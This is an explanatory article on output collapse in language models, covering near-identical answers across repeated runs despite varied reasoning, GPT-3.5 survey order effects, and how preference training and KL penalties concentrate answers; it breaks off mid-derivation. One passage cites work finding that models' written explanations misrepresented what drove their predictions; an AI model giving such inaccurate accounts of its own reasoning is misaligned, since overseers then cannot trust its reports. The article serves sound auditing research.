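# Output collapse in language models: when repeated answers agree and the reasoning behind them does not

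## What output collapse is, and what repeating a question measures

A large language model continues text by picking each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. People who rely on these models for decisions, and people who audit them, therefore often submit one prompt many times and count how often the answers agree. Output collapse occurs when a model's sampled final answers to a prompt concentrate on one option, however much the text leading to them varies. For example, a model may recommend approving a loan in 99 runs out of 100, but justify this by the applicant's income in some runs and by the collateral in others. An auditor who counts only the recommendations sees near-perfect consistency and misses the differences in the justifications.

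### How a model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

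where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, illustrate it with five tokens whose scores run from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.25. At a temperature of 1 the top token has a probability of about 31%. At 0.2 it has about 71%, and at 2 about 25%, not far from the 20% that an even spread would give. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token. At a setting of exactly zero the software makes no draw and takes the likeliest token each time, a procedure called greedy decoding.

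A response often has two parts. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before or beside its answer to derive or justify it. The final answer is the part that someone extracts and counts, such as a verdict, a letter or a number. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) extracted the first number after the words "The answer is" for arithmetic problems. One of their sample responses explains how many eggs a woman has left to sell and at what price, but only the figure 18 is counted. What the auditor extracts affects how stable the model looks. For this reason, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) uses separate agreement rates for the raw text and the extracted answer. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note that extracted answers are often much steadier than the text around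 them.

A run is one fresh call to the model with a given prompt and settings. The modal answer is the most common answer across runs, and the agreement rate is the share of runs that produce it.

Researchers repeat a prompt because a single response is one draw, and the next could differ. They usually average scores over several runs or take the most frequent output, according to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). Variation also matters to users, who lose trust in a system that approves a request on one attempt and denies it on the next, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for reserve estimates and capital allocations: the answer must be the same tomorrow, and an independent party must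 be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. Matching answers are evidence that the first condition is met, but not the second.

Scores for agreement between repeated answers can be very high. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports tests of both models on questions about H5N1 avian influenza, under five instructions for how to reason, including intuitive, analytic and Bayesian styles. Average reproducibility scores, which measure how close the responses are in meaning, were between 0.955 and 0.972 under all five. Some of the differences between styles were statistically significant, but they were small.

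### Other names for it

Researchers have not settled on the term "output collapse". They also use mode collapse, diversity collapse, the "correct answer" effect and, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), default collapse. These terms overlap but don't mean the same thing, mainly because researchers differ on which part of the output has to narrow.

Mode collapse usually concerns whole responses. For models trained by reward, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it as concentrating on a small set of high-reward responses and suppressing others that are equally valid. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with a target, such as a body of human writing, and counts the model as collapsed if its outputs resemble one another more than the texts in the target do. By that definition some models vary too much, so collapse has to be measured before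 anyone can claim it.

The term "diversity collapse" can cover a model's reasoning as well as its final answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions from a small model for each of a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how far the solutions differed in meaning. All three fell as training continued, until the model gave most of the probability to a single reasoning trace. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also uses the term for convergence on one reasoning path and one final answer. But Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, delete the reasoning traces before they measure anything, so their "output diversity collapse" concerns final answers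 alone.

The nearest equivalent to output collapse is probably "outcome-level mode collapse", from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Park and colleagues used the term "correct answer" effect for survey questions on which nearly every run of GPT-3.5 chose the same option, even though the questions concerned matters such as politics and moral judgement.

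In the small model that Dang and colleagues trained, answers and reasoning became less varied together, so counting answers would have shown fairly well how varied both were. The term "output collapse" covers both this case and the case where the answers narrow but the reasoning stays varied. An auditor who looks only at answers cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Three things that resemble it

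A competent model asked for seven times eight will answer 56 in nearly every run. Its agreement rate can match that of a collapsed output, but here the answers agree because the question has one right answer and the model has learned it. The idea of output collapse is useful where other answers were open, or where nobody has yet checked the most common answer. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separate the variety lost because the model stops making mistakes from the variety lost among correct outputs. Where there is no answer key, an auditor can change a detail that ought not to matter. If the most common answer changes too, the agreement did not come from knowledge of a right answer. GPT-3.5 chose a conservative label for itself in 99.6% of runs, and a liberal one in 99.3% after Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options.

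Greedy decoding also produces identical answers, for a reason that has little to do with how strongly the model favours them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that "calls for sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. On an ideal machine, greedy decoding writes "eggs" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would write "butter" in about half the runs. The perfect agreement at temperature zero comes from the decoding rule and conceals a near tie. (Real machines depart from the ideal, because small rounding differences can tip a near tie the other way.)

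Model collapse is a different process from output collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term widely known. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as the loss of performance when developers train successive generations of models on more and more machine-generated data. Common patterns take over and rare ones disappear. Output collapse can occur within a single generation, so an auditor can observe it in one model whose weights never change. The terminology can be confusing. *Position* (2025) lists at least eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict, and *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that one of the eight is sometimes called "mode collapse". The two processes can also end in similar states. Xie and Hu describe a limiting case in which a model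 trained only on its own output puts all its probability on a single outcome.

### How counting answers averages the reasoning away

Let $r$ stand for a reasoning trace and $a$ for a final answer. The probability that a run ends in answer $a$ is

$$p(a) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(a \mid r)$$

The probability $p(a)$ that a model gives answer $a$ is the sum, over every trace $r$ it might write, of the trace's probability $p(r)$ times the probability $p(a \mid r)$ that $a$ follows it. Wang and colleagues deliberately rely on this sum when they sample many solutions and keep the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning, a step they call marginalizing out the reasoning paths. This averaging helps with accuracy, which was their goal, but an auditor loses information. The share of runs that end in each answer estimates only $p(a)$, and many different combinations of $p(r)$ and $p(a \mid r)$ add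 up to the same $p(a)$.

The formula describes only the written text, so it holds whether or not the trace played any part in producing the answer. Sometimes the trace may have played no part, since *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written explanations misrepresented what had driven their predictions.

Entropy puts a number on what the averaging removes. It measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. For a reasoning trace $R$ and an answer $A$ drawn together,

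$$H(R,A) = H(A) + H(R \mid A)$$

The total variety across runs equals the variety in the answers, $H(A)$, plus the variety that remains in the reasoning once the answer is known, $H(R \mid A)$. Output collapse means that $H(A)$ is small, which does not limit $H(R \mid A)$. Reasoning stability is the degree to which runs with the same final answer also give the same reasons or evidence, and it is high when $H(R \mid A)$ is small.

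Suppose a model assesses a loan application and uses one of four rationales, each with probability 1/4: steady income, low debt, a long account history or good collateral. Each rationale leads to "approve" 99% of the time, so "approve" has an overall probability of 0.99 and $H(A)$ is about 0.08 bits. The answer gives no information about the rationale, so $H(R \mid A)$ is 2 bits. Nearly all the variety is in the rationales, which the auditor does not count. The probability that twenty runs all return "approve" is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, but any two of those runs share a rationale with a probability of only 1/4.

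Another model might always cite income and also approve 99% of the time. Its answer counts would follow the same distribution, so no number of repeats of this prompt could distinguish the two models by their answers. They may still answer differently for a second applicant who has the same finances but no collateral. If the rationale governs the answer, the model with four rationales might refuse whenever it cites collateral. Its approval rate would then fall to about 74%, while the income-only model's would stay at 99%. A third model that always cites collateral, and was just as consistent on the first application, would refuse the second applicant every time.

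To use $H(R \mid A)$, an auditor has to decide when two traces count as the same. If $R$ is the exact wording, almost every run differs and the entropy mostly reflects word choice. Grouping traces by the reason or evidence they give is more informative. Dang and colleagues could group theirs by the sequence of arithmetic operations, which works for school mathematics but would not work for a loan file.

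### What a repeat count can answer

Readers of a repeat count often take it to answer three questions at once:

- Is the answer repeatable?
- Is the answer right?
- Does the model reach it for the same reasons each time?

The count is direct evidence only of repeatability, and even there the auditor has to make assumptions. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* identifies the usually unstated assumption that all runs are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same over time. If a provider's system behaves differently next week, this week's agreement rate may not carry over. The number of runs also matters. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of giving a different answer, twenty runs will still all agree about 12% of the time.

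Checking whether the answer is right requires an outside standard, which repeating the question does not provide. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) states that "Reproducibility is not validity" and treats correctness as a comparison with human-checked annotations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reviews repeated-prompt studies in medicine, education and software engineering, and finds that correctness and consistency are only weakly correlated in them.

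There is a reasonable argument that agreement between answers is evidence of correctness. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones, because mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Taking the majority answer over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, so agreement was informative about correctness there. The most common answer was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems. The argument also depends on errors varying between runs, and a model with a fixed default towards one option will make the same error repeatedly.

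Some measures have names that suggest they compare reasoning, but they compare only final answers. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, present a score called Reasoning Consistency as a measure of reasoning stability. They compute it as the share of solutions that yield the most frequent final answer, so two solutions with nothing in common except the last line count as fully consistent. Chance-corrected agreement, which subtracts the matches expected by chance, has the same limit when its only input is final answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, succeeds or fails consistently. They separately measure whether it takes similar steps, because varying steps complicate a compliance audit.

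Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes the general problem as a measurement that gives the same reading whether or not the system is failing. In one case Bajaj cites, from a study by Pandey, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a further measurement would catch. Varied reasoning behind matching answers can be the second kind if the auditor has stored the traces, because the auditor can then estimate $H(R \mid A)$ from the same runs, at least for the reasons the model wrote down.

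## A survey answered a thousand times by GPT-3.5

Park and colleagues came across the "correct answer" effect while testing whether a language model could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. They drew on Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 published studies with thousands of people. Fourteen of these did not suit a text-only model, for instance because they used pictures or handwriting. The researchers gave the other 14 to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model usually known as GPT-3.5.

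The researchers ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, the default setting. When a study compared two versions of a question, they ran each version 520 times. Runs of the same version could differ only because of random sampling. The researchers had registered their analyses in advance without considering that nearly all the runs might agree.

In the sample prompt, GPT-3.5 had to answer with a single capital letter and no explanation, so questions of that kind left no written reasons to compare. One survey offers a partial substitute, because GPT-3.5 had to give a political label and then rate the moral concerns that tend to go with it.

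The researchers could analyse the data from eight of the 14 studies as planned. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of these, and the human participants in Many Labs 2 had done so in four.

### Six studies with almost no variation

In the other six studies, the answers to a central question hardly varied. Park and colleagues call an answer "correct" in this sense if at least 99% of runs give it, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The six studies were:

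- Graham and colleagues (2009), on the moral concerns of liberals and conservatives
- Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), on choosing between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, either for certain or with a 1% chance
- Hauser and colleagues (2007), on whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley
- Ross and colleagues (1977), on whether people would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial
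- Tversky and Kahneman (1981), on whether people would travel to a distant shop for a discount
- Knobe (2003), on how much blame or praise a company chairman deserves for a side effect of a decision

The planned statistics could not be computed because the answers varied too little. Graham and colleagues' study compares liberals with conservatives, but GPT-3.5 answered "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and "moderate" in the other four. Of the 6,966 people who answered the same question for Many Labs 2, 38% were liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

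The effect appeared only on some questions. Every run in the trolley study judged it impermissible to push a large man in front of the trolley, but the same runs split 36% to 64% on diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

### Changing the respondent and reversing the options

Two reviewers of the paper suggested that the runs agreed because the prompt did not describe any particular person. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the pushing question and told the model to respond as someone with a random gender, age, religion, ethnicity and level of education. They collected 982 responses covering 384 combinations, and the model called the push impermissible in every response. They did not try this on the other questions.

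They also reversed the order of the answer options for nine "correct answers" from the six studies. The table gives the share of runs that chose the original "correct answer" in each order.

| Question | "Correct answer" | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political label | Strongly conservative | 99.6% | 0% |
| Certain kiss or certain $50 | Kiss | 100% | 100% |
| 1% chance of kiss or of $50 | Kiss | 100% | 54% |
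| Pushing the man | Impermissible | 100% | 99.3% |
| Supermarket footage | Sign the release | 99.7% | 92.0% |
| Discount on the cheap item | Travel | 100% | 100% |
| Discount on the expensive item | Travel | 100% | 99.8% |
| Harmful side effect | A lot of blame | 100% | 93.7% |
| Helpful side effect | A lot of praise | 99.2% | 3.5% |

Park and colleagues counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it, and six of the nine passed. Even among those six, refusals to sign the supermarket release rose from 3 runs to 82.

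The effect of option order depended on the question. For the political label and the praise question, nearly every run chose whichever option came last. The blame question used the same seven-point format, but most runs still chose "a lot of blame" when it moved from the end of the list to the beginning.

If the last option is always labelled G, reversing the options cannot show whether a model favours the letter G or the last place. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews conflicting evidence on whether letter or position matters more. It concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy for models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's text interface.

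### What an auditor would have concluded

An auditor who used only the original order would have found "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs and could have reported a stable right-wing bias. One who used only the reversed order would have found "strongly liberal" in 99.3% and could have reported a stable left-wing bias. Each report would rest on about a thousand runs, but developers acting on one would adjust the model in the opposite direction from developers acting on the other. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because the auditor would only have measured the answers to the same wording more precisely.

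Mixing the two orders helps only if the auditor keeps the results for each order separate. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the answer scale moved a small model's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its remedy was to flip the scale in half the runs, which balances the average. On the political question, however, this would give about 50% strongly conservative and 50% strongly liberal answers. The model would appear divided between two extremes, even though it chose the last option nearly every time.

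The ratings that followed the label are more informative. In each run, GPT-3.5 rated how relevant 15 considerations were to judging right and wrong, three for each of five concepts: harm, fairness, loyalty to the ingroup, authority and purity. Park and colleagues compared the average ratings with those of human liberals, moderates, conservatives and libertarians. On authority, the self-described GPT liberals averaged 3.36 and the GPT conservatives 3.34, while human liberals averaged 1.88 and human conservatives 2.81. Based on the sum of absolute differences across the five concepts, both GPT groups were closest to human conservatives.

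The same sum shows that the label had little to do with the ratings. Human liberals and conservatives differ by 4.39 points over the five concepts, while the two GPT groups differ by only 0.60. Reversing the options moved the label from one end of the political scale to the other, but shifted the ratings by only about a seventh of the human gap. Park and colleagues describe this small shift as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model wrote a label first and then gave ratings that fitted it slightly better.

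It is less certain that the model had conservative moral views. By two other distance measures, the GPT liberals were closest to human moderates and almost as close to human conservatives. Both GPT groups also rated fairness higher than any human group did. Park and colleagues point out that the model may have strongly endorsed these values only because the survey asked about them.

The ratings also varied between runs that shared a label. Among the GPT conservatives, the standard deviation for purity was 0.94, not far below the 1.11 among human conservatives. Counting only the labels would miss this spread. The ratings are the closest this study comes to showing varied reasoning behind a uniform answer, though they are not written reasons.

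### Could the uniform answers be a trained stance?

Uniform answers can be reasonable. A thousand runs of one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a thousand people, and a person with a firm view would give the same answer each time. If a developer had trained a model to oppose pushing people in front of trolleys, 100% agreement would be the intended result. Park and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no access to the details of the model's training.

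The defence doesn't work for three of the answers. A stance should stay the same when the order is reversed, but the political label and the praise answer both fail this test completely. The preference for the kiss holds when both prizes are certain but falls to 54% when each has a 1% chance, which is odd for a settled preference.

It may well be right for the trolley answer, which stayed the same when the order changed and when the described person changed. In Many Labs 2, 83% of the human participants gave that answer too. But passing the test only shows that the answer does not depend on the detail that was changed. Another rewording might still change it, and the test does not show whether the developer intended the answer or the model picked it up from its training text.

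### What newer models do

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also give uniform answers to questions that divide people. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeated Many Labs studies with GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, and again could not calculate some of the effects because the models gave uniform "correct answers". In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), GPT-4 gave the number 19 in every run of one experiment in April 2024 and again in October.

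More recently, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol to answer policy questions as various personas. On housing, 98.8% of the personas put the same option in their top two, compared with 33.7% of human respondents. Over seven questions, the personas' answers differed from the population's by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the options shuffled. The order of the options explains little here, and describing different people to the model did not produce the variety found among real people.

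Large order effects seem to be less common than the GPT-3.5 results might suggest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports 33 runs for each combination of model and question, 12 with the options flipped. In 82.7% of the combinations, all 33 answers were identical, which supports the idea that many uniform answers are stable dispositions. However, on yes/no questions, the order shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by as much as 23.3 percentage points.

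Repeating a request can miss such effects even when they are moderate. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements. The model picked the same statement in 98.6% of cases when it received an identical request again, but swapping the two statements changed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repetition alone would have put the instability at 1.4%, about a sixth of the rate found by swapping.

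Question order also matters. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) asked simulated respondents the same 36 questions more than once. Up to 14% changed their answer to a given question when the questionnaire stayed the same, and up to 32% did so when the questions came in random order.

### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the widest recent measurement. Its first versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The current one covers 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1.0. Almost any familiar tree would be a valid reply, so a single right answer cannot explain agreement.

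"Oak" made up 95% of all answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

These figures combine agreement between models with agreement between runs of one model, and only the second is output collapse. Parikh also reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 2.6 different words in eight runs of an average prompt, GPT-6 Astra about 1.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1.4. A model can repeat itself while disagreeing with the others. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, though the usual answer was cheddar.

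Parikh measures how conventional a model is by averaging $-\log_2 p$ over its answers, where $p$ is the smoothed share of each answer among all the other models' replies. A lower score means more conventional answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24, but Parikh found no general trend across developers after separating small models from large ones. Parikh could switch off the reasoning that precedes the answer in 25 models, and 22 of them were more conventional with it on.

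People also favour oak, but much less strongly. In an earlier study of American students, 31% named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories Parikh could compare. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies, compared with 36% for people. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and each gave only one first answer.

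Wording changed the results here too. Diamond made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", the wording from the human study. An auditor asking practically the same question could find either a wide spread of answers or a near-consensus, depending on the wording.

### Why Cronbach's alpha failed

Uniform answers also disrupt the statistics that researchers use to check a survey. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a questionnaire that 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile had answered. Each model rated from 1 to 6 how strongly a person from one of these countries would express an emotion such as pride or guilt in a given situation. The researchers ran every prompt 190 times and treated each run as a participant.

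They planned to check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, as the human study had done. For $k$ questions, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores, so alpha is high when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. If all respondents give the same answers, every variance is zero and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero.

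Some of the models' answers had almost no variance, which made alpha unusable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly different raters rank a set of items. It averaged 0.76 between runs of the same model, which they describe as moderate to strong reliability. But alpha uses differences between respondents to check whether a group of questions belongs together, and W is higher when those differences are small, so the repetition that made alpha unusable could have raised W.

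Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how narrow the answers were by calculating how many equally common ratings would have the same entropy as the actual ones. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.79 out of a possible six, while real Americans averaged 4.94. Raising the temperature made no significant difference for most of the models. It widened Qwen 3's ratings considerably, but they then matched the human patterns less well.

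Low variance can make a statistic unusable or inflate it. In one study that Park and colleagues could analyse, respondents rated how generous a gift of an expensive scarf or a cheap coat seemed. The gap between the average ratings was about twice as large for GPT-3.5 as for people. But the standardised effect, which divides the gap by the spread of the answers, was about twelve times as large (9.25 against 0.78), mostly because the model's answers hardly varied. Bhattacharyya and colleagues met a similar problem with analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the variation inside them. They concluded that their 190 runs had behaved like repeated measurements of one participant.

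## How post-training concentrates a model's answers

Park and colleagues had no access to the details of GPT-3.5's training. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. This let them measure how varied the responses were before and after every stage.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. Olmo 3's post-training has up to three stages:

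- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, many of which other models wrote.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and the training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Many of the rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

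### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The study covers 13 versions of the model, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, with no post-training. Three "Think" versions write a reasoning trace before they respond, and were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Three "Instruct" versions respond directly and were trained on data from a wider range of sources. Six "RL-Zero" versions skipped the first two stages of post-training and started with reinforcement learning.

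Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, school mathematics, stories and contested questions. They deleted any reasoning trace, converted the rest of each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used the average distance between pairs of responses as the score. When the score is near 0, all 16 responses mean much the same thing. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

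| Versions | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning to imitate examples, before preferences or rewards entered the training. The Instruct model, whose fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow source of Think's examples and the recovery to Instruct's broader sources. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of broader sources, because the Instruct examples also left out reasoning traces, and a second round of fine-tuning might have changed the model anyway.

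The RL-Zero versions stayed varied but were much less accurate. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Post-training reduced variety in meaning more than in wording. In Think's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming the stories could easily miss how similar they had become.

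These scores also differ from agreement rates. The researchers compared whole responses, such as summaries or worked solutions, and two responses can be close in meaning overall but disagree on the verdict. On a set of contested questions, the variety in meaning among Think's responses fell by 78%, but a second model that classified pairs of responses as agreeing or conflicting still detected more contradiction than agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

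They also tested whether writing a reasoning trace narrowed the responses. They switched the traces off in the Think versions by supplying an empty one, and concluded that this did not restore variety on any task. The school mathematics results clearly support this, since the variety score stayed at about 0.05 even though the model solved fewer problems. The summary results are less clear. The score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and also rose on both news-summary tasks. However, summary quality fell sharply without the traces, so some of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

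### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of responses

Imitating a narrow set of examples produces narrow responses for a fairly obvious reason. Preferences can have the same effect even when the people who express them disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to turn their choices into a numerical reward. The training then raises the average reward but charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $u(y)$ the reward. The training maximises

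$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Putting both sums under one logarithm gives

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to the bottom of the fraction. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy, meaning the best assignment of probabilities to responses, is therefore

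$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(u(a)-u(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answers $a$ and $b$ equally often and 60% of raters prefer $a$. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives $a$ about 58 times as often as $b$ ($e^{10\ln 1.5} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$), so the answer that 60% of raters prefer makes up 98% of responses.

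*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result for two outcomes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. In the 60% example, the preferred response gains by a factor of $0.6^{10}/0.4^{10} = 1.5^{10}$, as before. The proposition also covers DPO, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

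The next table applies the formula to other values, again for two answers that start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If $\beta$ is low enough, the model gives the same answer almost every time, even when the raters were split nearly evenly. An auditor could then measure an agreement rate of 98% on a question that divided the raters 51 to 49.

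*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the KL penalty guarantees against mode collapse, because every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is correct if collapse means that the other responses become impossible. The guarantee is of little use in an audit, though, because a response with a probability of 0.0001% is very unlikely to appear in a thousand runs.

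The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. How much variety a training stage removes also depends on how much there was at the start. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little variety from Think because fine-tuning had already made the preferred and rejected responses alike, leaving only a weak signal to learn from.

### Answers that earn the same reward

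When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the best policy keeps their starting ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that equal rewards are common where an automatic check gives every correct solution the same score. If the starting model is nine times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the best policy is too, and lowering $\beta$ does not change that ratio. They conclude that the policy that best meets the training objective is often a collapsed one, so a better algorithm for the same objective would not remove the collapse.

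Without a penalty, the starting ratio need not survive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, analyses training that only maximises the average reward. In an idealised setting with a fixed list of outcomes, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes over training time $t$ as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

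where $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a wrong answer that earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.10 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rarer one. The common answer pulls ahead even though both are equally good, and its lead then helps it to grow further. The drift depends on there being something worse to learn from. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and this equation would predict no change.

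Dang and colleagues prove a related result for a model choosing among several equally good options and one bad one. Under two standard reinforcement learning methods without a KL penalty, the model ends up choosing a single good option. Random sampling is enough to break a perfect tie. For one of the methods, they show that adding a KL penalty prevents this and keeps the good options in their original proportions, but can't make the model's choices among them more varied than they were at the start.

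Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with any KL penalty, as long as the objective remains average reward. But adding the penalty changes the objective, and they accept later in the paper that the penalty opposes the collapse. These proofs also describe where training ends if it continues indefinitely. A real training run can stop long before it reaches a single answer, as Olmo 3's RL-Zero versions did when they kept 93% of their variety without a KL penalty.

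### When the reasoning narrows too

The formula for the best policy also predicts what happens to the reasoning. Divide a response into a reasoning trace $r$ and a final answer $a$, and suppose the reward depends only on the answer. Every trace that leads to $a$ then gains the same factor, $e^{u(a)/\beta}$, which cancels when the traces for that answer are compared:

$$\pi^*(r \mid a) = \pi_0(r \mid a)$$

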